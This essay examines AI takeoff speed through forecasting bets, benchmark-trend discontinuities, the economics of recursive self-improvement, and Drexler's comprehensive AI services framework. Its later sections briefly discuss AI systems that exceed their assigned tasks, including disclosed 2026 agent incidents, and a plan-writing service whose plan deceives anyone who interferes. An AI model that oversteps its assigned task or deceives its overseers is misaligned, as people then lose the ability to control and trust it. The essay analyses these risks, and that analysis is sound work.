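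The definition of AGI can also change how fast takeoff appears. Planned Obsolescence gives Cotra's view that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it, which makes them exaggerate how long takeoff from AGI to superintelligence will last. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will do half of all office work in 2028, do all of it in 2033, and become radically superhuman in 2035. The forecaster who calls the 2028 milestone AGI predicts a seven-year takeoff, while the one who calls the 2033 milestone AGI predicts a two-year takeoff. The first seems to have shorter timelines and expect a slower takeoff than the second, even though they agree about every event.

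### Yudkowsky and Christiano try to bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano would still have disagreed if they had worded their claims better. Yudkowsky thinks that small improvements in AI can produce enormous changes in what it does. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size after 10,000 generations, but if the average is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. He also notes that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world.

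Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. He expects that before any AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an earlier system would have done it in a month. Carl Shulman, who joined a later discussion, thinks AI that helps improve chips and software could by itself cause extreme acceleration. He thinks a huge leap from a single new algorithm at the same moment would be a separate and very unlikely event.

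These views sound different enough to bet on. Christiano asked for bets because Yudkowsky kept saying that events would catch people with Christiano's views flat-footed. They considered several:

- *AI that doubles the speed of AI research.* Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if AI helped design a chip that let people write a two-month paper in one month, and whether slow journal editors could prevent it from ever counting. Christiano said he meant the output of the whole field, bottlenecks included. Yudkowsky didn't know how anyone would measure that.
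- *Revenue from Codex,* OpenAI's programming model. Christiano expected it to climb quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky was open to betting on "literally anything else", but stagnation would have surprised neither of them, and they had no measure of how "jumpy" revenue was. Yudkowsky added that competition could keep revenue low even if the product was very valuable.
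- *Growth of 10 percent in world output in one year, before any catastrophe.* Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and agreed that growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

The growth bet came closest to testing their disagreement, but Yudkowsky could win it only when the world was about to end. Christiano later offered a version based on a 25 percent chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045, and admitted that it had the same flaw. This version was also much weaker than his own rule, since four years of 10 percent growth raise output by only 46 percent.

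In a sequel, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed a basket of AI benchmarks. Cotra suggested betting on how many would improve faster than their past trends over two or three years. Yudkowsky was nervous about how Christiano would define a break in the trend. He also expected benchmark trends to continue, partly because developers optimize for benchmarks, so he had little reason to bet against them. He would rather have bet on how intelligent a model seems to people, which is much harder to measure.

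Yudkowsky also explained why such bets kept falling through. He and Christiano each think their own view fits the present world, so each looks at existing trends before making a prediction. If the time AI takes to go from matching people to far surpassing them has been shrinking, both will predict that it will keep shrinking, and each will say the trend supports his theory. They then "fail to bet" because their predictions match.

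New results couldn't settle much either without agreed terms. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, an AI that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of current AI. But he said so after seeing the result, and they had not bet on how quickly an AI would learn Atari games.

### The question they settled on

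That month they did find one question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent. At 8 and 16 percent, a gold medal would favor Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1, while no medal would favor Christiano's by only about 1.1 to 1 (92 percent against 84).

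Even this question was ambiguous, because "by the end of 2025" could include a system built after that year's contest in July. In a comment on the forecasting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he would judge his own prediction by whether an AI built before July 15, 2025, solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold.

Yudkowsky won. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced soon after the contest that their models had solved five of the six problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* notes that the medals were unofficial, but Christiano confirmed the result.

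AI's gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were still weak evidence about takeoff. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The same models might not have won gold on a harder set of problems. Christiano had accounted for this variation in his prediction, raising his probability after looking at past contests because at least one set of problems in four years was fairly likely to suit machines. He had also said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question very carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's views much based on the outcome.

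## Which parts of takeoff can be measured now?

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find bets partly because "fast takeoff" combines several predictions, each of which could come true without the others. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which maps arguments about catastrophe from advanced AI, separates four questions in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*:

- *Intelligence explosion.* Will AI speed up AI research so much that progress becomes almost vertical over a large range of ability?
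- *Discontinuity.* Will AI's abilities jump suddenly around HLMI for some reason other than self-improvement?
- *Growth.* How fast will the world economy grow once HLMI is a mature technology?
- *Distribution.* Will many comparably powerful systems exist by then, or will one or a few projects be far ahead?

The project uses HLMI in a third sense, to mean machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. This excludes manual work. The table gives the project's summary of the views of three people and a skeptic.

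| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time for the economy to double | Keeps shrinking, with no significant doublings on the way | Keeps shrinking, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Weeks to months | Years or longer |
| Many comparable systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

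Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether there will also be a jump and whether one project will pull ahead. Hanson agrees with the skeptic on three of the four questions but expects an economy that doubles within months.

Nobody can yet observe how fast an economy with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) grows. The project starts from the two earlier accelerations in growth, which came with farming and industry. By themselves, these two cases would suggest that the economy will next double every few days or weeks, but they are very little evidence for such an extreme figure.

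There is some evidence on how capabilities are distributed among AI projects. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite an analysis that puts Chinese models about four months behind the leaders. They suspect the true gap is larger, because a four-month lag would mean that China already had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview. Even a good estimate could become outdated if a sudden jump in capabilities put one project ahead or easy imitation helped the others catch up.

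Most of the data concern the other two questions, discontinuity and the feedback that could cause an intelligence explosion.

### Years of progress in one jump

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, measures a discontinuity in years of past progress. Matthew Barnett quotes her definition in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. We extrapolate the earlier trend, see how far above it the new result is, and ask how long the old rate of progress would have taken to cover that distance:

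size of jump = (actual score − predicted score) / points gained per year

We can try this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 165 to 166 by early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which puts it three to seven weeks ahead of the trend.

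Epoch AI estimates each index score from a limited set of benchmark results, so the scores have a margin of error. At 15 points a year, one point equals about three and a half weeks of progress, so an error of a point or two could eliminate or double Astra's lead.

Grace leaves the choice of trend to judgment, and this choice can matter much more than the margin of error.

| Starting point | Assumed trend | Predicted score | Astra's lead |
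|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | 15 points a year | 166 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | 14 points a year | 165 | 7 weeks |
| Mid-August 2026 (161) | 15 points a year | 162 | 4 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | 8 points a year (invented) | 159 | 1 year |

Lifland and colleagues used 161 as the current score two and a half weeks before Astra's release. If that number is on the same scale as Epoch's scores, the best models had fallen about four points behind the trend from GPT-5, and Astra returned to it. The best score rises in steps as companies release models, so measurements that start just before a release will often show a jump.

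Barnett gives a historical example of the same problem. Technology advanced much faster in the 1800s than in the 1700s, so anyone extrapolating from the 1700s would have predicted far too little progress. Whether the Industrial Revolution counts as a discontinuity depends on how much earlier history the trend includes.

A smooth index could also hide a large jump in how useful AI is. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a hypothetical language model that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy on some test, exactly as the trend predicts. At 99 percent, the model can write news articles and plan a day ahead, while at 99.9 percent it can plan a year ahead and run a company.

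Similarly, a project may be nearly finished and still have produced few results. Someone who has done 99 percent of the work of copying a human brain into a computer probably doesn't have 99 percent of a mind. If HLMI depends on a final missing part in this way, today's trends would give little warning of it. But if it needs a great many separate breakthroughs of similar size, the last one shouldn't matter much more than the others.

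Safety researchers worry about jumps in capability because a method that works on today's systems might fail on the next ones. *takes on takeoff* mentions schemes in which AI systems supervise slightly smarter ones. These schemes fail if the next system is much smarter.

### When does the feedback loop speed up?

Better AI can help researchers build better AI, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this feedback does not by itself imply runaway growth. AI might improve at many tasks without improving at the ones that hold research back, and each new advance may be harder to find than the last.

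The simplest case shows what runaway growth would require. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles.

1. The AI researchers have done 100 units of research so far. They do another 100, which doubles the total.
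2. Efficiency has now doubled r times, so 2^r times as many AI researchers can work on the same chips.
3. Doubling the total again takes 200 units, twice as much work as last time.
4. Twice the work, done by 2^r times as many researchers, takes 2 / 2^r times as long.

| r | Researchers after each doubling of total research | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | 1.4 times as long |
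| 1 | 2 times as many | The same |
| 2 | 4 times as many | Half as long |

Progress therefore speeds up only if r is greater than 1, meaning that each doubling of research yields more than one doubling of efficiency. If r stayed at 2 and the first doubling took a year, the next would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Efficiency would become infinite within two years, though in reality some limit would stop this first.

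People still do much of the research, so the real loop is weaker. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend the condition to this case:

r × (rise in research effort from better AI) × (rise in AI capability from better software) > 1

Each rise is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another increases by 1 percent. If the product of these elasticities is greater than 1, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

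They estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency roughly tripled each year while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also tripled. For the last term, they use the ECI, where about 15 percent more efficiency raises a model's score by one point. So the loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by at least 15 percent.

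Recent gains seem to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this estimate is very likely too high, but even if it is right, productivity rose only 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

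The gap between 9 and 15 percent makes this result look more secure than it is. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves and base their threshold on one of the lower ones. The table gives the threshold under other estimates, with research inputs still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Required productivity gain per ECI point |
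|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, which is from 2026 and covers all of training, 9 percent would be enough if Anthropic's fourfold figure is about right. But research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

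### Would a shortage of chips block the loop?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI came up with ten times as many ideas but labs had only enough chips to test as many as before, progress might hardly speed up.

How much extra research labor would speed up progress depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing models. In a common economic model where one input can partly replace another, that share implies that ten times as much research labor with the same computing power would speed up progress by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.2. If labor can't replace experiments at all, the extra labor adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues report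 that Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this by studying how companies responded to changes in the prices of labor and computing power, but the results were inconclusive.

Chips may also limit progress in another way, because some software improvements pay off mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the software and T is the computing power for training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. AI could then discover brilliant methods that nobody has enough chips to use. Companies can buy more chips with the money better AI earns them, though this makes for a slower loop.

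AI companies could learn the most about this by giving research teams random amounts of labor and computing power, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a fairly cheap alternative, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. If managers said that extra researchers would help little without extra computing power, that would be evidence that computing power limits the loop.

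The loop might also run for a while and then stop. If low-level software already uses chips at 50 percent of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. AI may quickly exhaust improvements like this, which are easy to check, while making little progress on harder questions such as how a model should learn. Outsiders could at first mistake this brief spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion.

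### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies have published several measures of how much their systems contribute to AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude "leads". The same month, OpenAI announced in its *Research acceleration* update that it had built an "automated research intern". Most of the other figures in the table come from Cunningham and colleagues.

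| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads, under human supervision | 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February |
| Can OpenAI's system do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it? | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| How often Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people at Anthropic | 64 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models |
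| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many as in 2024 |
| Productivity gain estimated by Anthropic's staff | About 4 times |
| Productivity gain estimated by technical workers in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power spent on running coding models internally | Grew 100-fold in six months |
| Has Anthropic seen a sustained twofold acceleration in progress? | No |

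These results can all be true, even though the last row may seem to conflict with the others, because they describe different stages between AI doing work and progress speeding up.

The 26 percent figure is about who leads the work. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest one task at a time at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. (Claude also helps with work that people lead, which would add to this.)

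Likewise, if people became four times as productive and labor counted for a third of research effort, progress with the same chips would speed up by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times, which is still less than double. The METR survey's estimates would give only 1.1 to 1.3 times. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. The 100-fold increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because a share can't exceed 100 percent and so must have started at 1 percent or less.

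The lack of a visible acceleration also doesn't prove that the loop is weak. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI progress can begin to amplify itself before anyone notices it speeding up. Progress can also be fast without amplifying itself, for instance because researchers were already very productive. And if companies learn from one another's advances, the industry as a whole can have a self-amplifying loop even when no single company does. Anthropic could therefore measure its own loop correctly and still miss the industry-wide one.

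Forecasts of research automation also need to distinguish automation from acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 METR study in which experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Clark may well be more optimistic about AI than the others, but we can't infer that from these numbers alone, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

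### The companies grade themselves

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its work Claude led. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements, and its definition of an intern doesn't specify a success rate. In November, its agents succeeded at 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours, which are much shorter than the "few days" in the definition. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of that length.

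Independent evidence shows a smaller gain. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study in which AI sped up software developers by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The speed-up at a leading AI company could be anywhere between METR's estimate and the fourfold gain the company's employees estimate, and that range is too wide to show how strong the loop is.

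Sarma and colleagues consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners who assume long timelines should reconsider once AI has "substantially automated" more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26 percent is about halfway to that threshold only if "leads" and "substantially automates" mean the same thing, and neither term has a standard test.

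Sarma and colleagues also think that AI companies are best placed to track this, but that they may not want to share their findings, because doing so could help competitors or attract regulators. A company raising money has the opposite incentive, to make its automation sound impressive. Outsiders who can't check the data don't know whether to adjust it up or down.

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for research. A company could release that figure without revealing its methods.

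### Takeoff as the gap between milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts a date for each of several milestones and treats takeoff speed as the time between them, which avoids the words "fast" and "slow".

- *Automated coder:* the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):* AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the group's definition of AGI.
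- *Artificial superintelligence (ASI):* AI is far better than the best people at these tasks.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a takeoff in which AI first automates coding and then research taste (the judgment needed to choose promising experiments), after which a feedback loop leads to an intelligence explosion.

Two forecasters who use this chain can see whether they disagree about when takeoff starts or how long it lasts. But the first milestone is hard to observe because it depends on a hypothetical choice. A company will probably keep both its engineers and its AI, so anyone checking the milestone would have to trust what its executives say they would give up.

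The group used to estimate the date of the automated coder from METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon such a system would need. Its favorite method now is to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding, or "uplift". If an engineer with AI works twice as fast, the uplift is 2 and the *extra* speed is 1. The group assumes that this extra speed doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

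Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a final uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

| Change | Months remaining | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
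| Current uplift is 4 (Anthropic's internal survey) | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 (bottom of METR's range) | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months (trend in Anthropic's surveys) | 15 | November 2027 |
| Final uplift is 32 (the group's full model) | 25 | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about how much AI helps today moves the forecast date by about two and a half years, more than either of the other changes. Researchers could measure this now, and good measurements would greatly improve the forecast.

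The group also extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Revenue is easier to check than uplift but less directly related to coding ability. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him basically the same date. He also found support in the scenario *AI 2027*, because events seem to be moving at about 75 percent of its pace, which would put the automated coder in mid-2027. I think this agreement is weak support, since Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all of these calculations himself. The group admits that its members may have subconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

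### The latest dates

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in August and had published no newer forecasts by late November. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. His results from the model were 70 and almost 90 percent for the same dates, which he thought was too confident.

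One reader of the August update noted that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away, which would put it before about March 2029. In January 2026, his median had been December 2030. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The forecasters adjust the gaps between milestones as well as the dates. Their model originally left out the time it takes to retrain an AI after discovering better software. Adding this made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, which would speed takeoff up. Halstead allows for this by limiting how long the model can take to get from the automated coder to TED-AI. He sets the limit at two years in a quarter of the simulations, five years in another quarter and ten years in another, and sets no limit in the rest. He also sets a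 minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case research has slow steps that the model leaves out.

These limits are rough guesses, but anyone who disagrees can say which one is wrong. For example, a commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had dates close to Lifland's, but expected the automated coder a little sooner and TED-AI a little later. He therefore expects a longer takeoff, even though they nearly agree about when AGI will arrive.

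## What did comprehensive AI services predict, and how has it fared?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how a large collection of AI services could together provide general ability, even if no single service was general. He thought it was misleading to picture one system that can do everything, as people who forecast AGI or superintelligence usually do. He calls the endpoint comprehensive AI services. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he explains that "comprehensive" corresponds to "general" in AGI.

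### How services could add up to general ability

A service is a task done for a client, which can be a person or another program. Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well. But if developers train it only for the quality and efficiency of its translations, its task stays narrow, because the training doesn't reward using that knowledge for anything else.

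Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles. Each request goes to the service whose tile it falls on. Software could choose that service by representing requests and services as lists of numbers and finding the closest match, much as Alibaba already matched customers with products. A request that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a slower and more expensive service that builds new services. Drexler considers this ability to fill any gap equivalent to general intelligence.

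Drexler also separates learning from competence. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems, and we would still call her intelligent. Similarly, a company can pool the experience of a million self-driving cars, train a better driving system centrally, and send every car the same upgrade, so no car has to learn by itself. Drexler therefore allows the developer to do the learning, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues require an AGI to store new memories itself.

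AI research is another set of tasks that services can take over. His argument is short:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate every human task, little by little.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate all of AI research.

None of these steps needs an AI that modifies itself. They also don't imply when or in what order the tasks will be automated, so nobody can score the argument on its timing.

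### A forecast, a proposal and a reply

People have used "comprehensive AI services" to mean a forecast that advanced AI will grow out of present-day services, and a proposal that developers should build AI this way because it is safer. They have also used it as a reply to the picture, familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, of one agent that improves itself until it can overpower everyone. In his slides, Drexler calls the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

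An event can count against the forecast without counting against the proposal or the reply. If every company started building self-improving agents tomorrow, the forecast would look wrong. But the proposal could still be good advice that the companies had ignored, and they could still have had another option, as the reply claims. Drexler sometimes combines the forecast and the reply in one phrase, as when he writes that powerful services "will (or readily could)" come before equally powerful agents. "Will" is a prediction, but "readily could" might be true even if the services never came first.

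He thought it likely that people would build dangerous AGI agents unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want to. He uses "AGI agent" to mean an autonomous system that modifies itself and pursues goals in the world. Agents with limited jobs, such as self-driving cars, are one kind of service.

His argument depends on at least four claims that evidence can bear on.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
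|---|---|---|
| Specialized systems outperform a single general one | Separately trained systems lead in different fields | The same general models lead in most fields |
| Valuable work comes in bounded tasks | Customers mostly buy results with a budget and a clear end | Much of the value comes from open-ended goals, or from work that nobody can divide up |
| AI research can be automated without a unified agent | Many systems do parts of the research, and developers test and release each new model | Rapid progress comes from one system rewriting itself |
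| Markets don't push services toward long-running agency | Companies keep people in charge of decisions at little cost | Companies that let AI act alone for longer outcompete the rest |

### One general model or many specialists?

Drexler expected specialized AI systems to do better partly because human organizations rely on specialists. A chemist and a financial manager train separately because their fields have little in common. He also thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at proposing Go moves, recognizing faces and translating French.

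Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), objected that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If a legal service and a medical service both need to read, reason and plan, it is more efficient to build those abilities once. Developers also don't know the best way to divide up thinking, and systems trained as a whole had already beaten systems assembled from human-designed parts.

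Evidence since then favors Ngo's view. General-purpose models got the top scores that OpenAI reported on GDPval, its test of paid work. GPT-6 Astra both solves research-level mathematics problems and learns unfamiliar games. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had envisioned specialized systems, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that general agents would be more complex to build than services.

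He also pointed out that companies adapt general models to particular jobs through instructions and extra training. Suppose a firm uses one model to translate contracts, check code and prepare tax returns. Drexler defines services by what they do, so his framework allows us to count three services even though there is only one model. But this doesn't support the claim that specialists outperform generalists, because the same general model does all three jobs.

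Counting the parts inside a model as services doesn't make the prediction correct either. Drexler cites a 2017 translation model that sent pieces of each sentence to a few of its thousands of small networks. During training, those networks came to specialize in different aspects of language. Ngo replies to such examples that a service needs a specific, known task. Otherwise, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as any other agent.

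### How much work has a clear end?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming anyone. Unless it was instructed extremely carefully, it might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replied that it makes no sense to treat cancer research as one task. Laboratories develop techniques and run experiments, managers choose between proposals, and regulators decide what researchers may try on patients. Different AI systems could help with each of these tasks, and the law already requires human oversight at the riskiest points.

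Ngo doubted that all intellectual work divides cleanly among separate services. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how several services would share the understanding of an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that wrote the critique.

In late 2025, AI did far better on GDPval's single documents than on the whole freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which is consistent with this objection. But the two tests also used different kinds of work, so the gap doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from fitting the parts of a project together.

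The freelance results don't refute Drexler either. Each project was hard, but it was bounded because it had a client, a fee and a finished product. Drexler's services are meant to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and those bounds can be large. An AI that spends three days and $500 repairing a program and then stops provides a bounded service, while one told to maximize a shop's profits indefinitely does not, even if it acts for only a minute a day.

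So the fact that AI systems now work on some tasks for days is weaker evidence against this claim than it seems. Comparing customers' spending on assignments with and without an end date would be more informative.

Bounded services can also combine into something that isn't bounded. Rohin Shah, who summarized Drexler's report in 2019, suggested a pair of services with limited jobs. One thinks for an hour and produces a plan, and the other carries out the plan's next step. Although a dangerous agent might try to gain resources or avoid being shut down, he at first thought the pair would not.

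Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, disagreed, arguing that an hour is long enough to produce a plan for curing cancer that includes deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah accepted this, and said that the dangerous aims would then be in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He still thought this would be easier to deal with, since people could read the plan before another service acted on it. But that protection depends on someone reading the plan, and people in a hurry could skip that step.

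### Research without a self-improving agent

The claim about AI research has held up best. AI systems now do part of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the improvements come from each company's development process. Anthropic developed and released Opus 4.8 as a new model, for example, rather than Opus 4.7 rewriting itself.

Someone who accepts Drexler's model could still expect a fast takeoff, though one spread across many systems instead of concentrated in a single agent. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is the same whether the feedback passes through one machine or a whole company. Drexler saw "no obvious limits" to the pace of progress, and warned that familiar risks such as crime and economic disruption might arrive sooner than people expect.

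However, Drexler expected a variety of specialized tools to do the research, such as programs that search for better network designs. Companies now instead give much of the work to many copies of the same general model, each of which can act as an agent for hours.

That matters for his safety proposal, which relies on *different* systems checking one another. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 10 percent of the time. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three miss the flaw only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies of one model with exactly the same blind spots, all three still miss it 10 percent of the time. Different instructions might make copies more independent, but that needs to be tested by measuring how often the copies make the same mistakes.

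### Does competition favor agents?

Drexler argued that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". Customers want tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and if services can do them all, a self-modifying agent adds risk but nothing useful. He accepted that competition would push people to give AI control where speed is critical, as in missile defense and financial trading. But he thought quality matters more than speed in strategy. An AI that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and senior people will want to keep the authority to choose among them.

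Ngo expected that authority to erode. If one AI recommends a strategy and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either's work, the company has no reason to keep paying her. The company might then combine the two systems and tell them to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

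Shah thought people could stay involved without slowing things down much. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps: he checks that the directions don't lead down a closed road, then nearly always follows them. Ngo answered that people in this position could only stop the AI, like a board of directors overseeing a chief executive.

Gwern Branwen had made a more general case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act, so an AI that can act on its own is worth more. An AI that can choose its own actions can also choose what to compute and which data to learn from, which should make it better at the task.

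The time lost to waiting depends on how often people have to approve something. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and each step takes an AI one minute to do and a person ten minutes to check.

| What a person approves | Total time |
|---|---|
| Every step | 550 minutes |
| The plan only | 60 minutes |
| Nothing | 50 minutes |

A company gains a great deal by no longer approving each step, but very little by no longer checking the plan. This supports Branwen on routine actions and Drexler on strategy. However, the argument assumes the plan still makes sense at step 50. In longer jobs the AI has to change its plan, and people must either check the new plan or let the AI decide.

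Developers now sell agents that work for long periods without approval at every step, so the broad claim that markets don't favor long-running agency has failed. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents went beyond their assigned tasks. Drexler had already conceded in 2023 that language models made general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that developers would probably build them even though services had reduced their value.

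These products aren't AGI agents in his sense, because customers choose their goals and the models don't normally retrain themselves while they work. Limiting his prediction to AGI agents in that sense would defend it, but would also make it much less useful. Someone who read in 2019 that agents offered no compelling value would not have expected companies to compete over how long their agents could work alone. The narrower claim that leaders will keep strategic decisions for themselves has hardly been tested, because AI doesn't yet give consistently better strategic advice than the best people.

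### Which would come first?

Drexler's safety proposal also depends on timing. He hoped people would have superhuman services before anyone built a superhuman agent, and could use those services to improve security and work out how to control such agents. Dai asked why there would be any delay, since as soon as the services existed, somebody could connect a planner to a system that carries out plans, or use the services to design an agent.

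Drexler answered that AGI agents would need conceptual breakthroughs and services would not. Shah saw some merit in this, since methods at the time produced systems that optimized only over short periods. But he agreed with Dai that the question was crucial and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

Judging by current models, the delay could be short. The same model can answer a single question or play a game for hundreds of moves, depending on the software around it. This evidence is only indirect, because no one has superhuman services in every field yet, and an agent capable of threatening the world might still need something that current agents lack.

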